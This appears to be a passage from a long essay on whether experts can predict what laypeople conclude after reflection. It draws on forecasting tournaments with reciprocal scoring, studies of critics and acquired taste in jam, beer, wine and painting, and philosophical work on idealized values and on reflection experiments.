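
The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it only weakly outperformed a forecast of no change and didn't outperform a simple extension of past trends. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. Lay opinion on many policy questions also moves slowly, as the small shifts in most Deliberative Polls suggest.

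Waiting longer won't do much to show which forecasts of human extinction were more accurate, because they can only be scored if humanity survives. In that case, a forecast of 3% will get a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% will get about 0.00001, a difference too small to notice among the scores for other questions.

### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful forecasts when no outcome will ever settle the question. The organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

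If participants are rewarded for agreeing, they could all win by giving the same silly answer. Suppose three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and collect a prize only if their answers are identical. They could all write 0, all write the first number they find online, or all do serious research and write 500 million. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the research, the others can match that person only by doing it too.

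The incentive can be written as an equation. Suppose that a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize for matching other people, with weight π. Let t be her best estimate of the truth and m her best estimate of the other forecasters' average. If she loses satisfaction with the square of her distance from each, her best answer (f) is a weighted average:

f = (αt + πm) / (α + π)

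In the model used by Karger and colleagues, everyone receives an unbiased clue about the truth, so a forecaster has no reason to expect the others to be higher or lower than her. She therefore reports what she believes. But if she knows that the others share a mistake, the prize gives her a reason to move her answer toward theirs. For example, if she expects 400,000 deaths, thinks the others will say 280,000 and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will answer 310,000.

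Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have less bias to correct for. They reply similarly to the worry that forecasters will ignore private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so forecasters who know of the article do better to take it into account. That calculation assumes independence, but people who read the same news and trust the same models will tend to miss the same things.

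In a June 2021 experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. Some could win $100 for being closest to the actual outcomes, some for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and some only by lottery. On the main measure, people paid to match the panel were as accurate as people paid to match the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which scored the whole range each person thought likely, people paid to match the panel did slightly worse than people paid to match the outcomes.

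This shows that the method can motivate people to forecast carefully. It doesn't show that they can predict a group that disagrees with them. The paper gives each group's median forecasts, four of which appear here:

| Forecast for June 30, 2021 | Paid to match the panel | Paid to match the outcome | The panel's own median |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Covid-19 deaths in India | 2,464 | 2,406 | 1,565 |
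| Covid-19 cases in New York City | 243 | 217 | 165 |
| High temperature in New York City (°F) | 76 | 77 | 82 |
| Earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more | 133 | 130 | 180 |

On seven of the ten questions, people trying to predict the outcome came closer to the superforecasters' median than people trying to predict the superforecasters. Most of the differences are small, but the people paid to predict the superforecasters seem to have largely given their own best guess about the outcome, perhaps because they had no idea how the superforecasters' view would differ. An expert asked what laypeople would conclude might do the same, and the forecast (F) would then just repeat the expert's own verdict (E).

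### When everyone makes the same mistake

The other study in the paper had no control group and used the method as its designers intended. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid-19 and how much each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would reduce that number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both thought that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives.

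Their agreement on the policies is hard to check, but their forecasts of total deaths can be compared with the reported numbers. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported just under 379,000. That total was at about the forecasters' 75th percentile, within the range they considered plausible. For 2021 the combined median was about 110,000 deaths, and the country had nearly three times that many by the end of September. The 2021 miss suggests that most of them made the same error, possibly because they had read the same epidemiological models. A prize for matching the other team couldn't have corrected that error.

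Later research supported the teams' view that banning large gatherings would do little, but several analyses found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the forecasters were judging a stricter order than most American states had adopted.

A shared error matters less when the aim is to predict opinion. If 200 citizens deliberate and reach a mistaken conclusion, a forecaster who predicted that conclusion is still right. But the forecast can be checked only if the citizens actually deliberate. Suppose two panels of physicians win money by matching each other's predictions of what patients would want after studying their options. If both panels underestimate how frankly patients want to hear bad news, their predictions can still match and win the money. This method, called reciprocal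 scoring, can motivate experts to think harder about a deliberation that never takes place, but real deliberations are needed to find out whether they understand the public.

### Predicting the other side

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted the median forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters, so the results show how well each group understood the other.

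Experts and superforecasters were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting what other superforecasters would say, but this may only be because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. On this evidence, experts have no general advantage in predicting what thoughtful outsiders will say.

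The 2025 article by Karger and colleagues reports that people who were strongly concerned about AI overestimated how concerned others were. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others share one's views. If physicians or AI researchers have this tendency too, their forecasts of what laypeople would conclude after reflection will lean toward their own conclusions. Judges in the four-city study largely avoided the error when they predicted jury verdicts, but judges see many verdicts, while AI researchers never learn what the public would have concluded about extinction after a year of study.

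The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were best at predicting others also gave lower estimates of every risk. The lower estimates may be more accurate, since someone who understands other forecasters probably understands the world, but false consensus could produce the same correlation. More than half of the participants were superforecasters, whose estimates were mostly low, so someone with a low estimate who assumed that everybody agreed would have predicted them well without any special insight.

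### Who predicts human behavior well?

An expert who forecasts the outcome of a deliberation has to guess how a group of people will respond to an unfamiliar experience. Economists have tested that skill in a simpler setting. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) had nearly 10,000 online workers alternately press two keys for ten minutes, and tested 18 ways of motivating them, such as bonuses or comparisons with other workers. They showed academics in economics and psychology the results for three of these and asked them to predict the other 15. Of the 314 academics they contacted, 208 predicted all 15.

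The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of as few as five academics was a large improvement over relying on one. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Academics who were more highly cited or had published on the particular kind of incentive were no more accurate than the others, although the academics had expected highly cited colleagues to do better.

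Students and online workers did worse than the academics at predicting how many points people would score, but they were just as good at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the academics'. The online workers came from the same platform as the people whose behavior they were predicting, so they may have had a good sense of what would motivate people like them. It may therefore be worth asking laypeople, as well as experts, to forecast what other laypeople will conclude. Their forecasts might be especially useful for identifying which of several proposals will gain the most support, even if they misjudge how much.

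Forecasters' past accuracy was a better guide to their performance than their academic status. DellaVigna and Pope selected the 20% of undergraduates and doctoral students who did best on some of the forecasts, and this group beat the academics by 15% on the others. However, the task was artificial, and the forecasters spent only a few minutes on it. Experts might have a larger advantage where details matter, as in health insurance.

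The main findings hold up on a wider range of research. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was again informative, academics were only slightly more accurate than other people, and expertise in the field of the study didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Similarly, the most confident trial lawyers succeeded much less often than they predicted. Forecasters also overestimated effect sizes.

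Experts may have particular trouble predicting whether a change in procedure matters. Chicago Booth's *Why experts are often bad at predicting test results* describes later work in which DellaVigna and Pope varied the participants and the task and got broadly similar results. They asked 70 behavioral experts to predict how much such changes would affect the results, and Pope describes the experts' record as mixed at best. An expert on public participation might therefore be wrongly confident that a longer event or a different briefing would change a citizens' assembly's conclusions.

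### Forecasting a deliberation directly

None of these forecasters had to predict what ordinary citizens would think after studying a policy. A direct test would be easy to add to a Deliberative Poll. Before the event, the organizers would give experts the initial poll results and the briefing materials, then ask them for their own answer to each question and a forecast of the participants' average answer at the end. They would seal both and pay the experts according to how accurate their forecasts were. Asking for both would also discourage experts from giving their own opinion as the forecast.

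The initial poll would again be the benchmark. As with expert verdicts, a forecast is more accurate than the poll only if opinion moves more than halfway from the poll to the forecast, so the expert must get the direction right and predict less than twice the actual shift. An expert who correctly predicted the direction of every shift in America in One Room but expected each to be twice as large as it was would have done no better than the initial poll.

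DellaVigna and Vivalt's findings suggest that such overestimates are likely. The remedy is to shrink the forecasts toward the initial poll by an amount learned from earlier deliberations:

corrected forecast = L0 + k × (F − L0)

Here L0 is the initial lay judgment, and k is the fraction of the predicted shift that usually occurs. Suppose 40% of the public initially supports a rule on AI agents and experts forecast 60% after deliberation. If past shifts were half as large as similar experts had predicted, k is 0.5 and the corrected forecast is 50%. A separate k for each kind of question would be better, since experts may overestimate movement on divisive issues and underestimate it on unfamiliar ones. Estimating each k would require results from many deliberations.

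## Do critics anticipate what people come to like?

Taste differs from most subjects people deliberate about because only a person's own response determines whether they like a wine or a painting. That response can still change with experience, so someone who hated their first bitter beer may come to love the style. A critic who praises such a beer may be describing what other people would enjoy if they kept drinking it. Checking whether critics are right about this is another way to test whether expert judgment predicts what laypeople conclude after reflection, though here the reflection involves more tasting and looking than debating.

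### Why a critic's pleasure might matter to anyone else

Hume made the classic argument for relying on critics in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He accepted that beauty is a feeling things produce in people, not a quality of the things themselves, but he thought some people judge it better than others. He argued that people's feelings are "obscure and confused" when they first encounter any kind of art, and that they learn to notice each merit and fault only through practice. Prejudice and inexperience in comparing works also distort their judgment. Hume concluded that the true standard of taste is the joint verdict of practiced, perceptive and unprejudiced critics.

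He illustrated their skill with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine and both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Bystanders laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong. The key proves that the men could detect what others missed, but not that the bystanders would have enjoyed the wine less if they had learned to taste the leather.

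Hume used the test of time as evidence of what people enjoy. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. In Hume's view, the rules of criticism only summarize what people have found pleasing in many countries and ages. If readers enjoy features of a poem that critics condemn, the critics' rule is wrong: "If they are found to please, they cannot be faults".

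John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test in *Utilitarianism*. The better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. (Full-information theories of value extend this idea to a person's whole life.) Mill knew that some of these people choose the supposedly lower pleasure, and replied that they had usually lost the capacity for the higher one. That may be true of some of them, but if people are disqualified because of what they choose, the test can't show that a ranking is wrong.

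The philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why people who are happy with what they already enjoy should care what ideal critics like. He answered that critics who appreciate works that have lasted can indicate what would reward other people who took the trouble to appreciate it. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* follows Levinson in treating a standard of taste as a means of prediction, which people want because it helps them find the works that will please them most.

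Understood this way, the claim is testable. If Levinson is right, how much people like a work after gaining experience (L1) should be closer to the critics' verdict (E) than to their own first impressions (L0). Testing this also requires deciding what counts as considering a work, because thinking about why one likes a work can have a very different effect from getting to know it.

### Thinking about reasons

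In the best-known experiment on giving reasons, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The experts had ranked the five jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to a description of the procedure written for teaching by the psychologists Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel. After tasting the jams, some students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each one, which they were told was just to organize their thoughts. The others filled in a questionnaire about why they had chosen their college major. An experimenter threw these pages away, and a second experimenter, who didn't know which group each student was in, collected anonymous ratings of the jams.

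Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel put the average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' at nearly 0.6 for students who had only tasted the jams. For students who had listed reasons, it was below 0.2, which isn't reliably different from zero. The experts therefore predicted first impressions fairly well but more deliberate judgments badly. Reflection moved the students away from the experts' view, so the movement ratio (g) would be negative.

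The difference of around 0.4 between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few students. If a student's ratings were unrelated to the experts', the correlation across five jams would typically be about 0.5 above or below zero. Averaging over 25 students reduces that error to about 0.1, and the error in the difference between two such groups is about 0.14. The choice of jams is a bigger limitation. The five ranged from the best to nearly the worst, which made them easy to tell apart, and students would probably have agreed less with the experts about jams ranked 11th to 15th. Listing reasons might also have had a smaller effect with a different set of jams.

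Wilson and Schooler found the same pattern when 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler explain the two results differently. Analyzing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. A student might write that a jam is lumpy because lumps are easy to describe, and then mark it down even though the lumps had never bothered her. Evaluating many attributes makes people's judgments more moderate. Someone who would have rated two courses 8 and 4 out of 10 may find good and bad points in both and rate them 6.5 and 5.5, so something trivial can change which one they choose.

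The students who listed reasons did not necessarily end up with worse preferences, since an expert's rating is a questionable standard for how much someone else should like jam. A comment on the forum post *Thinking Too Much* adds that if the experts had judged without introspection, students who introspected would naturally disagree with them. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that attitudes people form after thinking about reasons might be better informed and less impulsive, but suggest that such changes can still do harm because people left to themselves often make satisfactory choices.

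People's later satisfaction is a better standard than expert opinion, since it is the judgment of the person who made the choice. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel report that consumers who deliberate exhaustively over a large purchase, such as a car, tend to be less satisfied with it. That supports Wilson and Schooler's view, although these consumers may also be harder to please.

These results suggest a risk in asking people for reasons when eliciting their considered judgments about taste. Deliberative Polls rely on participants giving each other reasons, which makes sense for a policy whose effects people can describe. But if a developer asks readers to explain why they prefer one of two AI-written stories, the readers may favor the story whose merits are easier to put into words. The jam experiment doesn't count against Hume, because he wanted critics to return to a work several times and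 compare it with many others, while the students had one spoonful of each jam.

### Gaining experience

To find out how experience changes taste, McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, analyzed 15 million online ratings of beer, wine, food and films, written over at least ten years. They started from a standard recommender system, which predicts a rating from four components:

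predicted rating = α + βᵤ + βᵢ + γᵤ·γᵢ

Here α is the overall average, βᵤ is how generous user u is, βᵢ is how well people like product i, and the last term measures how well the product's features fit the user's tastes. McAuley and Leskovec fitted five versions of this system, one for each level of experience. A computer assigned each rating to the level that predicted it best, on the condition that users never moved down a level. Users could advance at their own pace, start as experts or never become experts.

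This model's squared prediction error on users' latest ratings was, on average, 14% lower than that of a system that ignored time and 10% lower than that of a model in which the whole community's tastes changed together. So community-wide changes in fashion didn't fully explain the changes in people's ratings. Users at the same stage tended to rate a product similarly, even if they had reached that stage years apart.

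To identify acquired tastes, McAuley and Leskovec subtracted a product's βᵢ among beginners from its βᵢ among experts. On the site RateBeer, beginners gave higher ratings to almost all lagers, and experts to almost all strong ales, which are more bitter. But the differences were at most about half a star out of five, and the two groups mostly liked and disliked the same beers. Both disliked Bud Light and liked Firestone XV, one of the site's most popular beers, but experts felt more strongly about each. This pattern also appeared strongly for films, less strongly for food and on the other beer site, and not at all for wine.

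Part of this pattern could be an artifact. A product's average rating includes the experts' own ratings, and on most of the sites users wrote more reviews at the highest experience level than at any other, so products that experts happen to favor will tend to have high averages. The small size of the differences is more informative. If experience rarely changes a beer's rating by more than half a star, beginners' ratings already predict well what they will like later, and an expert can improve on them only slightly. Experts would be most useful for choosing between products that beginners rate about equally, such as a lager and a strong ale.

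The "experts" here are experienced customers, not professional critics. Their ratings are closer to L1 than to E, so they show how liking changes with experience but not whether a beer critic could have predicted the change.

### Who stays to become a connoisseur

Experienced users may also be unrepresentative. McAuley and Leskovec compared users who stopped reviewing for at least six months with those who remained. Both groups started at about the same level, but those who later left advanced more slowly, and the gap was visible after only a few reviews. The model infers experience from ratings, so advancing slowly means that a person's ratings took longer to resemble the experts'. Someone who has tried 300 beers and still prefers lager may count as inexperienced. Beginners who don't come to share the experts' taste are therefore more likely to stop reviewing, and the remaining users make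 that taste look more universal than it is.

Suppose that a fraction q of beginners would come to love strong ale if they tried enough of it. Of these, a fraction s₁ stay on the site, while a smaller fraction s₀ of the others stay. The share of experienced users who love strong ale is then

q·s₁ / (q·s₁ + (1 − q)·s₀)

If q is 30%, s₁ is 80% and s₀ is 20%, the share is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. In a survey of people who know both lager and strong ale, most would prefer the ale, which would make it the better pleasure by Mill's test, even though 70% of beginners would never have come to love it. Because the model follows individuals over time, there is good reason to think that the tastes of people who stayed really changed. But the model can't show what the people who left would have liked if they had continued.

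*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analyzed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States, where 506 volunteers tried 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew which wine was which. Tasters rated each wine from 1 (bad) to 4 (great) before discussing it. About 12% had some training, such as a sommelier course.

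Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. Trained tasters seemed to like them more, though the evidence for a positive relationship was weak (p = 0.095). The difference between the two groups was clearer (p = 0.015). These are the average ratings that Goldstein and colleagues' regression predicts:

| Price of the bottle | Untrained tasters | Trained tasters |
|---|---|---|
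| $5 | 2.26 | 2.03 |
| $10 | 2.23 | 2.10 |
| $26 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| $100 | 2.12 | 2.30 |

Price is only a stand-in for a critic's verdict, but Goldstein and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which wine experts rated expensive wines higher. They conclude that most drinkers shouldn't expect to enjoy a wine more just because experts like it. However, price and training together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings, so two tasters with the same training could easily disagree more about a wine than the trained and untrained groups did on average.

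If training caused the difference, the table would give Levinson's argument limited support. Learning about wine would raise a person's enjoyment of a $100 bottle by about 0.2 points but lower their enjoyment of a $10 bottle by about 0.1. It would increase enjoyment only for people who regularly drink wine costing more than about $26. Someone who knew this might reasonably decline to acquire the taste, even if critics correctly predicted what that person would like afterward.

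But training may not be the cause. Goldstein and colleagues ask whether the trained tasters acquired their taste or had an innate ability that led them to take a wine course. They also describe experiments by Roman Weil that suggest many people can't detect the qualities in question. Tasters received three glasses, two of which held the same wine, and had to pick the odd one out. When the wines came from a good and a bad vintage, 41% succeeded, compared with 33% by chance. Those who could tell the vintages apart were about as likely to prefer the bad one as the good one.

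To separate acquired taste from selection, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a wine course and test them blind before and after. Without such an experiment, it is safest to read a critic's recommendation as predicting only that people who resemble the critic will come to like the wine. Similarly, a novelist who grades AI-written fiction may anticipate what devoted readers of literary novels would prefer, but not what most chatbot users would prefer if they read more.

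### Does exposure make the critics right?

Experiments on exposure avoid much of the selection problem because the researcher decides what people see. But they suggest that critics can change taste as well as predict it, which is another reason for caution.

*Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure* (Cutting, 2003) studies a case in which official experts had strong opinions about new art. Caillebotte, a painter and collector, left his Impressionist pictures to France when he died in 1894. Jean-Léon Gérôme, an influential academic painter, reportedly said that for the state to accept "such filth would be a blot on morality". After years of negotiation, the state took 38 pictures and rejected the rest. Many of the pictures it took now hang in the Musée d'Orsay and are among the most famous paintings in the world, so Gérôme badly misjudged what the public would come to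 like.

Cutting matched 66 pictures from the collection with 66 others by the same artists that were similar in date, style and subject. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and counted 4,232 reproductions of the 132 images in 980 books. When 166 undergraduates saw the pairs, they preferred the more frequently reproduced picture 59% of the time, although they said they recognized fewer than 3% of the images. The authors and curators who chose what to reproduce therefore predicted the students' taste somewhat better than chance.

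Other results suggest that the reproductions had partly created the preference. Children aged 6 to 9, who had seen little Impressionist art, chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time. Students who had taken an art history course showed no stronger preference than those who hadn't, which weakens the reply Hume could make, that the children lacked practice. The students preferred the pictures from Caillebotte's collection that are not in the Musée d'Orsay to their matches only 42% of the time. But once Cutting took account of how often each picture had appeared in books, being in the Orsay made no difference. The state's selection looks like good judgment partly because the state then publicized the pictures it chose.

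Cutting then tried to reverse the preference. During 21 meetings of a psychology course, he showed students the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. When 116 students later compared the pairs, they chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in a similar class that hadn't seen the slides. About six extra seconds of viewing one picture in each pair can't have taught the students much about art, so the preference that disappeared probably hadn't come from careful reflection.

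If critics decide which works people see, and people come to like what they have seen, the critics' predictions will come true whether or not the critics recognized anything valuable. This possibility weakens the test of time as evidence for critics. The same problem arises when jurors or judges learn each other's views before deciding. To test critics fairly, researchers must give the works critics reject as much exposure as the works they praise.

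### Does bad art wear out?

Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, describe an experiment that came close to this. They suspected that exposure had made people like Cutting's pictures more because the pictures were all good. So they compared paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics", with paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected 19th-century English painter. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, more than 100 students took part. During their classes, an experimental group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated how much they liked every painting.

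Students liked Kinkade's paintings less when they had seen them more often. In their summary, Meskin and colleagues claim only that exposure didn't make students like Millais's paintings less, but the University of Leeds quotes a member of the team as saying that it made students like them more. Either way, the critics' low opinion of Kinkade correctly predicted which way students' opinions of his work would move. A forecaster who relied on first impressions would have expected no change.

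In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting objects that one painter can't represent all bad art. A fair comparison would need at least two bad painters and two good ones, all from the same period, and the results would have to be similar within each pair. Kinkade and Millais worked more than a century apart and differ in many ways besides quality. Students might have tired of some feature of Kinkade's style that some good painters share. Cutting still accepts that exposure might work differently for good and bad art. He says he never denied that quality matters and left it out of his research because he didn't know how to measure it.

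Another problem arose when Meskin and colleagues looked for a second bad painter for follow-up experiments. They considered Armen Eloyan, whose critics had written that the paint seemed to be squeezed straight onto the canvas with "juvenile impulsiveness". By the researchers' criterion, people like bad art less as they see more of it, but after a while they started to like Eloyan's paintings, so they dropped him. If researchers remove the supposedly bad painters whose work people come to like, the remaining ones will confirm the theory almost by definition. A sound test of the critics would choose the painters in advance from the critics' verdicts and keep any whose work people unexpectedly came to enjoy.

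## Is there one conclusion that reflection would reach?

All the comparisons so far assume that considered lay judgment is a single definite answer, which an expert either predicts or doesn't. That is reasonable for a jury, because a trial ends with a verdict. But alignment research is concerned with what people would conclude with far more knowledge and time than any trial allows, and that process has no definite end. If two sensible ways of reflecting would lead the same person to different answers, an expert's apparent accuracy depends on which one the researcher uses.

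### The fully informed adviser

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem by asking what is good for a single person. In full-information theories, as the philosopher Dale Dorsey describes them, a person's good depends on what they would desire if they had, for example, full information or full experience, not on what they desire now.

Peter Railton proposed an influential version in 1986. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Railton treats the ideal self as an adviser rather than a model to imitate, because the ideal self and the actual self have different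 needs. For example, someone who knows everything has no use for a guidebook but would still advise an ordinary traveler to buy one.

A doctor could easily predict Lonnie-Plus's advice, because Lonnie wants to settle his stomach and is only wrong about how to do it. Prediction is harder when information would change a person's goals.

In 1988 David Velleman criticized a similar theory by Richard Brandt, in which rational desires are those that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Velleman objected that people can represent the same facts in many ways, which may produce different desires. A patient could learn the risks of an operation from a table of death rates, a film of the surgery or a conversation with the widow of someone who died from it. All three might be accurate, and requiring vividness doesn't settle which should count.

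David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a further problem in the mid-1990s. To choose among all the lives open to her, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. A written description may not convey that, but living each life would change her before she began the next. After 40 years as a concert pianist, she couldn't experience farming as someone who had never known anything else would. Erasing her memory before each life and restoring all her memories at the end might not help, because the person who remembered all those lives would have her own character, which would affect how she saw each one. Rosati argued that what a person can appreciate depends on her traits, and that no single set of traits would let her appreciate every life she might lead.

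These objections matter little for small decisions. A patient choosing between two blood pressure drugs doesn't need to compare all her possible lives, and a few facts about side effects may be enough. The objections matter much more for a decision such as whether to have children, because becoming a parent can change the standards by which people judge parenthood.

### Someone has to choose the procedure

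In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more generally against treating an idealized self as the authority on what a person should value. He assumes that people's desires, principles and habits of thought form a tangle full of conflicts, which idealizing is supposed to turn into coherent values. An analyst therefore has no fixed list of goals to hold constant while imagining a person with more knowledge, and no finished values against which to check whether the procedure has gone wrong.

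Suppose an altruist learns that reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would make her an egoist. If her ideal self has read everything, that self is an egoist who considers the novel a revelation, while her present self might call it brainwashing. People usually tell persuasion from brainwashing by asking which one leads to the truth, but on this view there is no truth about her values apart from what the procedure produces.

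Carlsmith considers several ways to pick a procedure and finds problems with all of them. An analyst could require full information, whether or not the person agrees, but that doesn't determine the order in which the person should learn things, or how much weight a simple principle should have against a strong intuition. The analyst could use the procedure the person favors now, but she may be undecided, or favor one she would come to regret. Using the procedure her ideal self would favor is circular, because a process that turned her into a fanatic could also make her approve of that process. Carlsmith concludes that the facts don't settle the matter and that the person has to choose, both during reflection and at the end.

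One reply is to look for conclusions that most reasonable procedures share. Carlsmith agrees that this may work to some extent. Few, if any, of his plausible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can call that goal a mistake without deciding which self to trust. But such agreement is likely to rule out only absurd options, and an overseer mainly needs help with contested ones. Someone also has to decide which procedures count as reasonable.

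Another reply is to let the person choose the procedure in small steps. People often agree on the first improvements, such as getting some sleep, checking the facts and hearing the other side. She could approve one improvement, then let her slightly better-informed self choose the next. She would never have to defer to a being whose reasons she couldn't follow. This seems the better reply in practice, since it gives the decision to the person whose values are at stake. It doesn't guarantee a single conclusion, though, because she might choose a different first step on a different day.

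If procedures for reflection disagree, there may be no right answer to miss, so a person without firm views may lose nothing by trusting one. But a person who is already convinced that doctors should be honest with patients could give up something she cares about for a result that depended partly on what she happened to read first.

### Does a minute of thought change people's answers?

These arguments show that reflection could lead to different conclusions, but not how often it does. Some evidence comes from a dispute about philosophical method. Philosophers often test a theory against their intuitions about imaginary cases, and surveys have found that many laypeople don't share those intuitions. One defense of the method is that respondents answer without thinking and would agree with philosophers if they reflected.

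Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (*On Second Thought*, 2021) tested this defense in five online experiments. They excluded about a quarter of the original participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, which left 1,803. They chose cases on which philosophers largely agree and laypeople don't. A control group read a case and answered. Other groups had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, expected double pay for a correct answer, knew they would have to explain their answer, or first solved a math puzzle meant to encourage analytic thinking.

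| Case | Participants | Usual view among philosophers | Effect of encouraging reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman reads the correct time from a stopped clock | 179 | She doesn't know the time | None detected |
| The same case, with only the pay and explanation groups | 264 | She doesn't know the time | Answers moved away from philosophers' |
| A student gives the right exam answer without conviction | 385 | If she knows it, she believes it | None detected |
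| An executive hears that a policy will make films better, or worse | 701 | Whether he knows this doesn't depend on which it is | None detected |
| A man credits Gödel with a proof that someone else discovered | 274 | By "Gödel" he still means Gödel | None detected |

The experiments made 18 comparisons between groups encouraged to reflect and control groups. Kneer and colleagues count two as showing some influence, both in the second clock experiment and in the direction away from the philosophers' view. Only the effect of pay was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.004), and it wouldn't remain significant after a strict correction for 18 comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.003. In the first clock experiment, the same two methods had seemed to move people toward the philosophers' view. The safest reading is that neither method had a dependable effect.

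Laypeople's initial answers differed greatly from the philosophers' verdicts. In the exam case, more than 80% of the control group said the student knew the answer, while only about 30% of those asked about belief said she believed it. The experiments would probably have detected a medium-sized effect of reflection. They could have missed a small one, but a small effect wouldn't have closed a gap this large. People's first answers therefore predicted their answers after brief reflection much better than the philosophers' verdicts did.

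The methods were weak, however. Doubling a payment of 20 to 50 cents gives people little reason to think hard. Each person also answered under only one condition, so the experiments can't show whether reflection moved some people one way and others the opposite way. If so, an expert might predict the group's average correctly without knowing what any one person would conclude.

Kneer and colleagues suggest that people change an answer on reflection when they can recognize it as a mistake by their own standards, as with a trick math problem. When they are confident and see no mistake, they use the extra time to find reasons for what they already think. This plausibly explains why laypeople moved so little toward experts in some of the risk studies, though the experiments didn't test it directly.

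Some philosophers reply that a minute of thought in a survey isn't what they mean by reflection. Antti Kauppinen, for example, requires a dialogue in which a philosopher varies the examples, draws out implications and separates what a sentence means from what it suggests. Kneer and colleagues answer that philosophers usually judge a case without such a dialogue and compare cases afterward, to explain their judgments. They also warn against defining reflection so that anyone who remains biased counts as not having reflected.

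That is a strong answer in a dispute about how philosophers work, but it doesn't help predict what people would conclude after long study. We want to predict a person's eventual view, whether or not philosophers reach theirs in the same way. Conversation can supply objections that people wouldn't have thought of alone, so we can infer little from these results about what a week of good discussion would do.

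### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Expertise might make judgments more stable even if brief reflection doesn't. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In "Switch," someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. In the other case, someone either pushes a hiker into its path or drops a person there through a trapdoor.

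Half of the participants, chosen at random, were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to different versions or descriptions of the case. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The instructions had some effect, since the median time spent on the first case rose from 49 to 98 seconds.

On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. The order of the cases alone caused this difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Neither philosophical training nor the instructions to reflect detectably reduced the effect. Among 99 philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equally bad when Switch came first and 56% when it came second.

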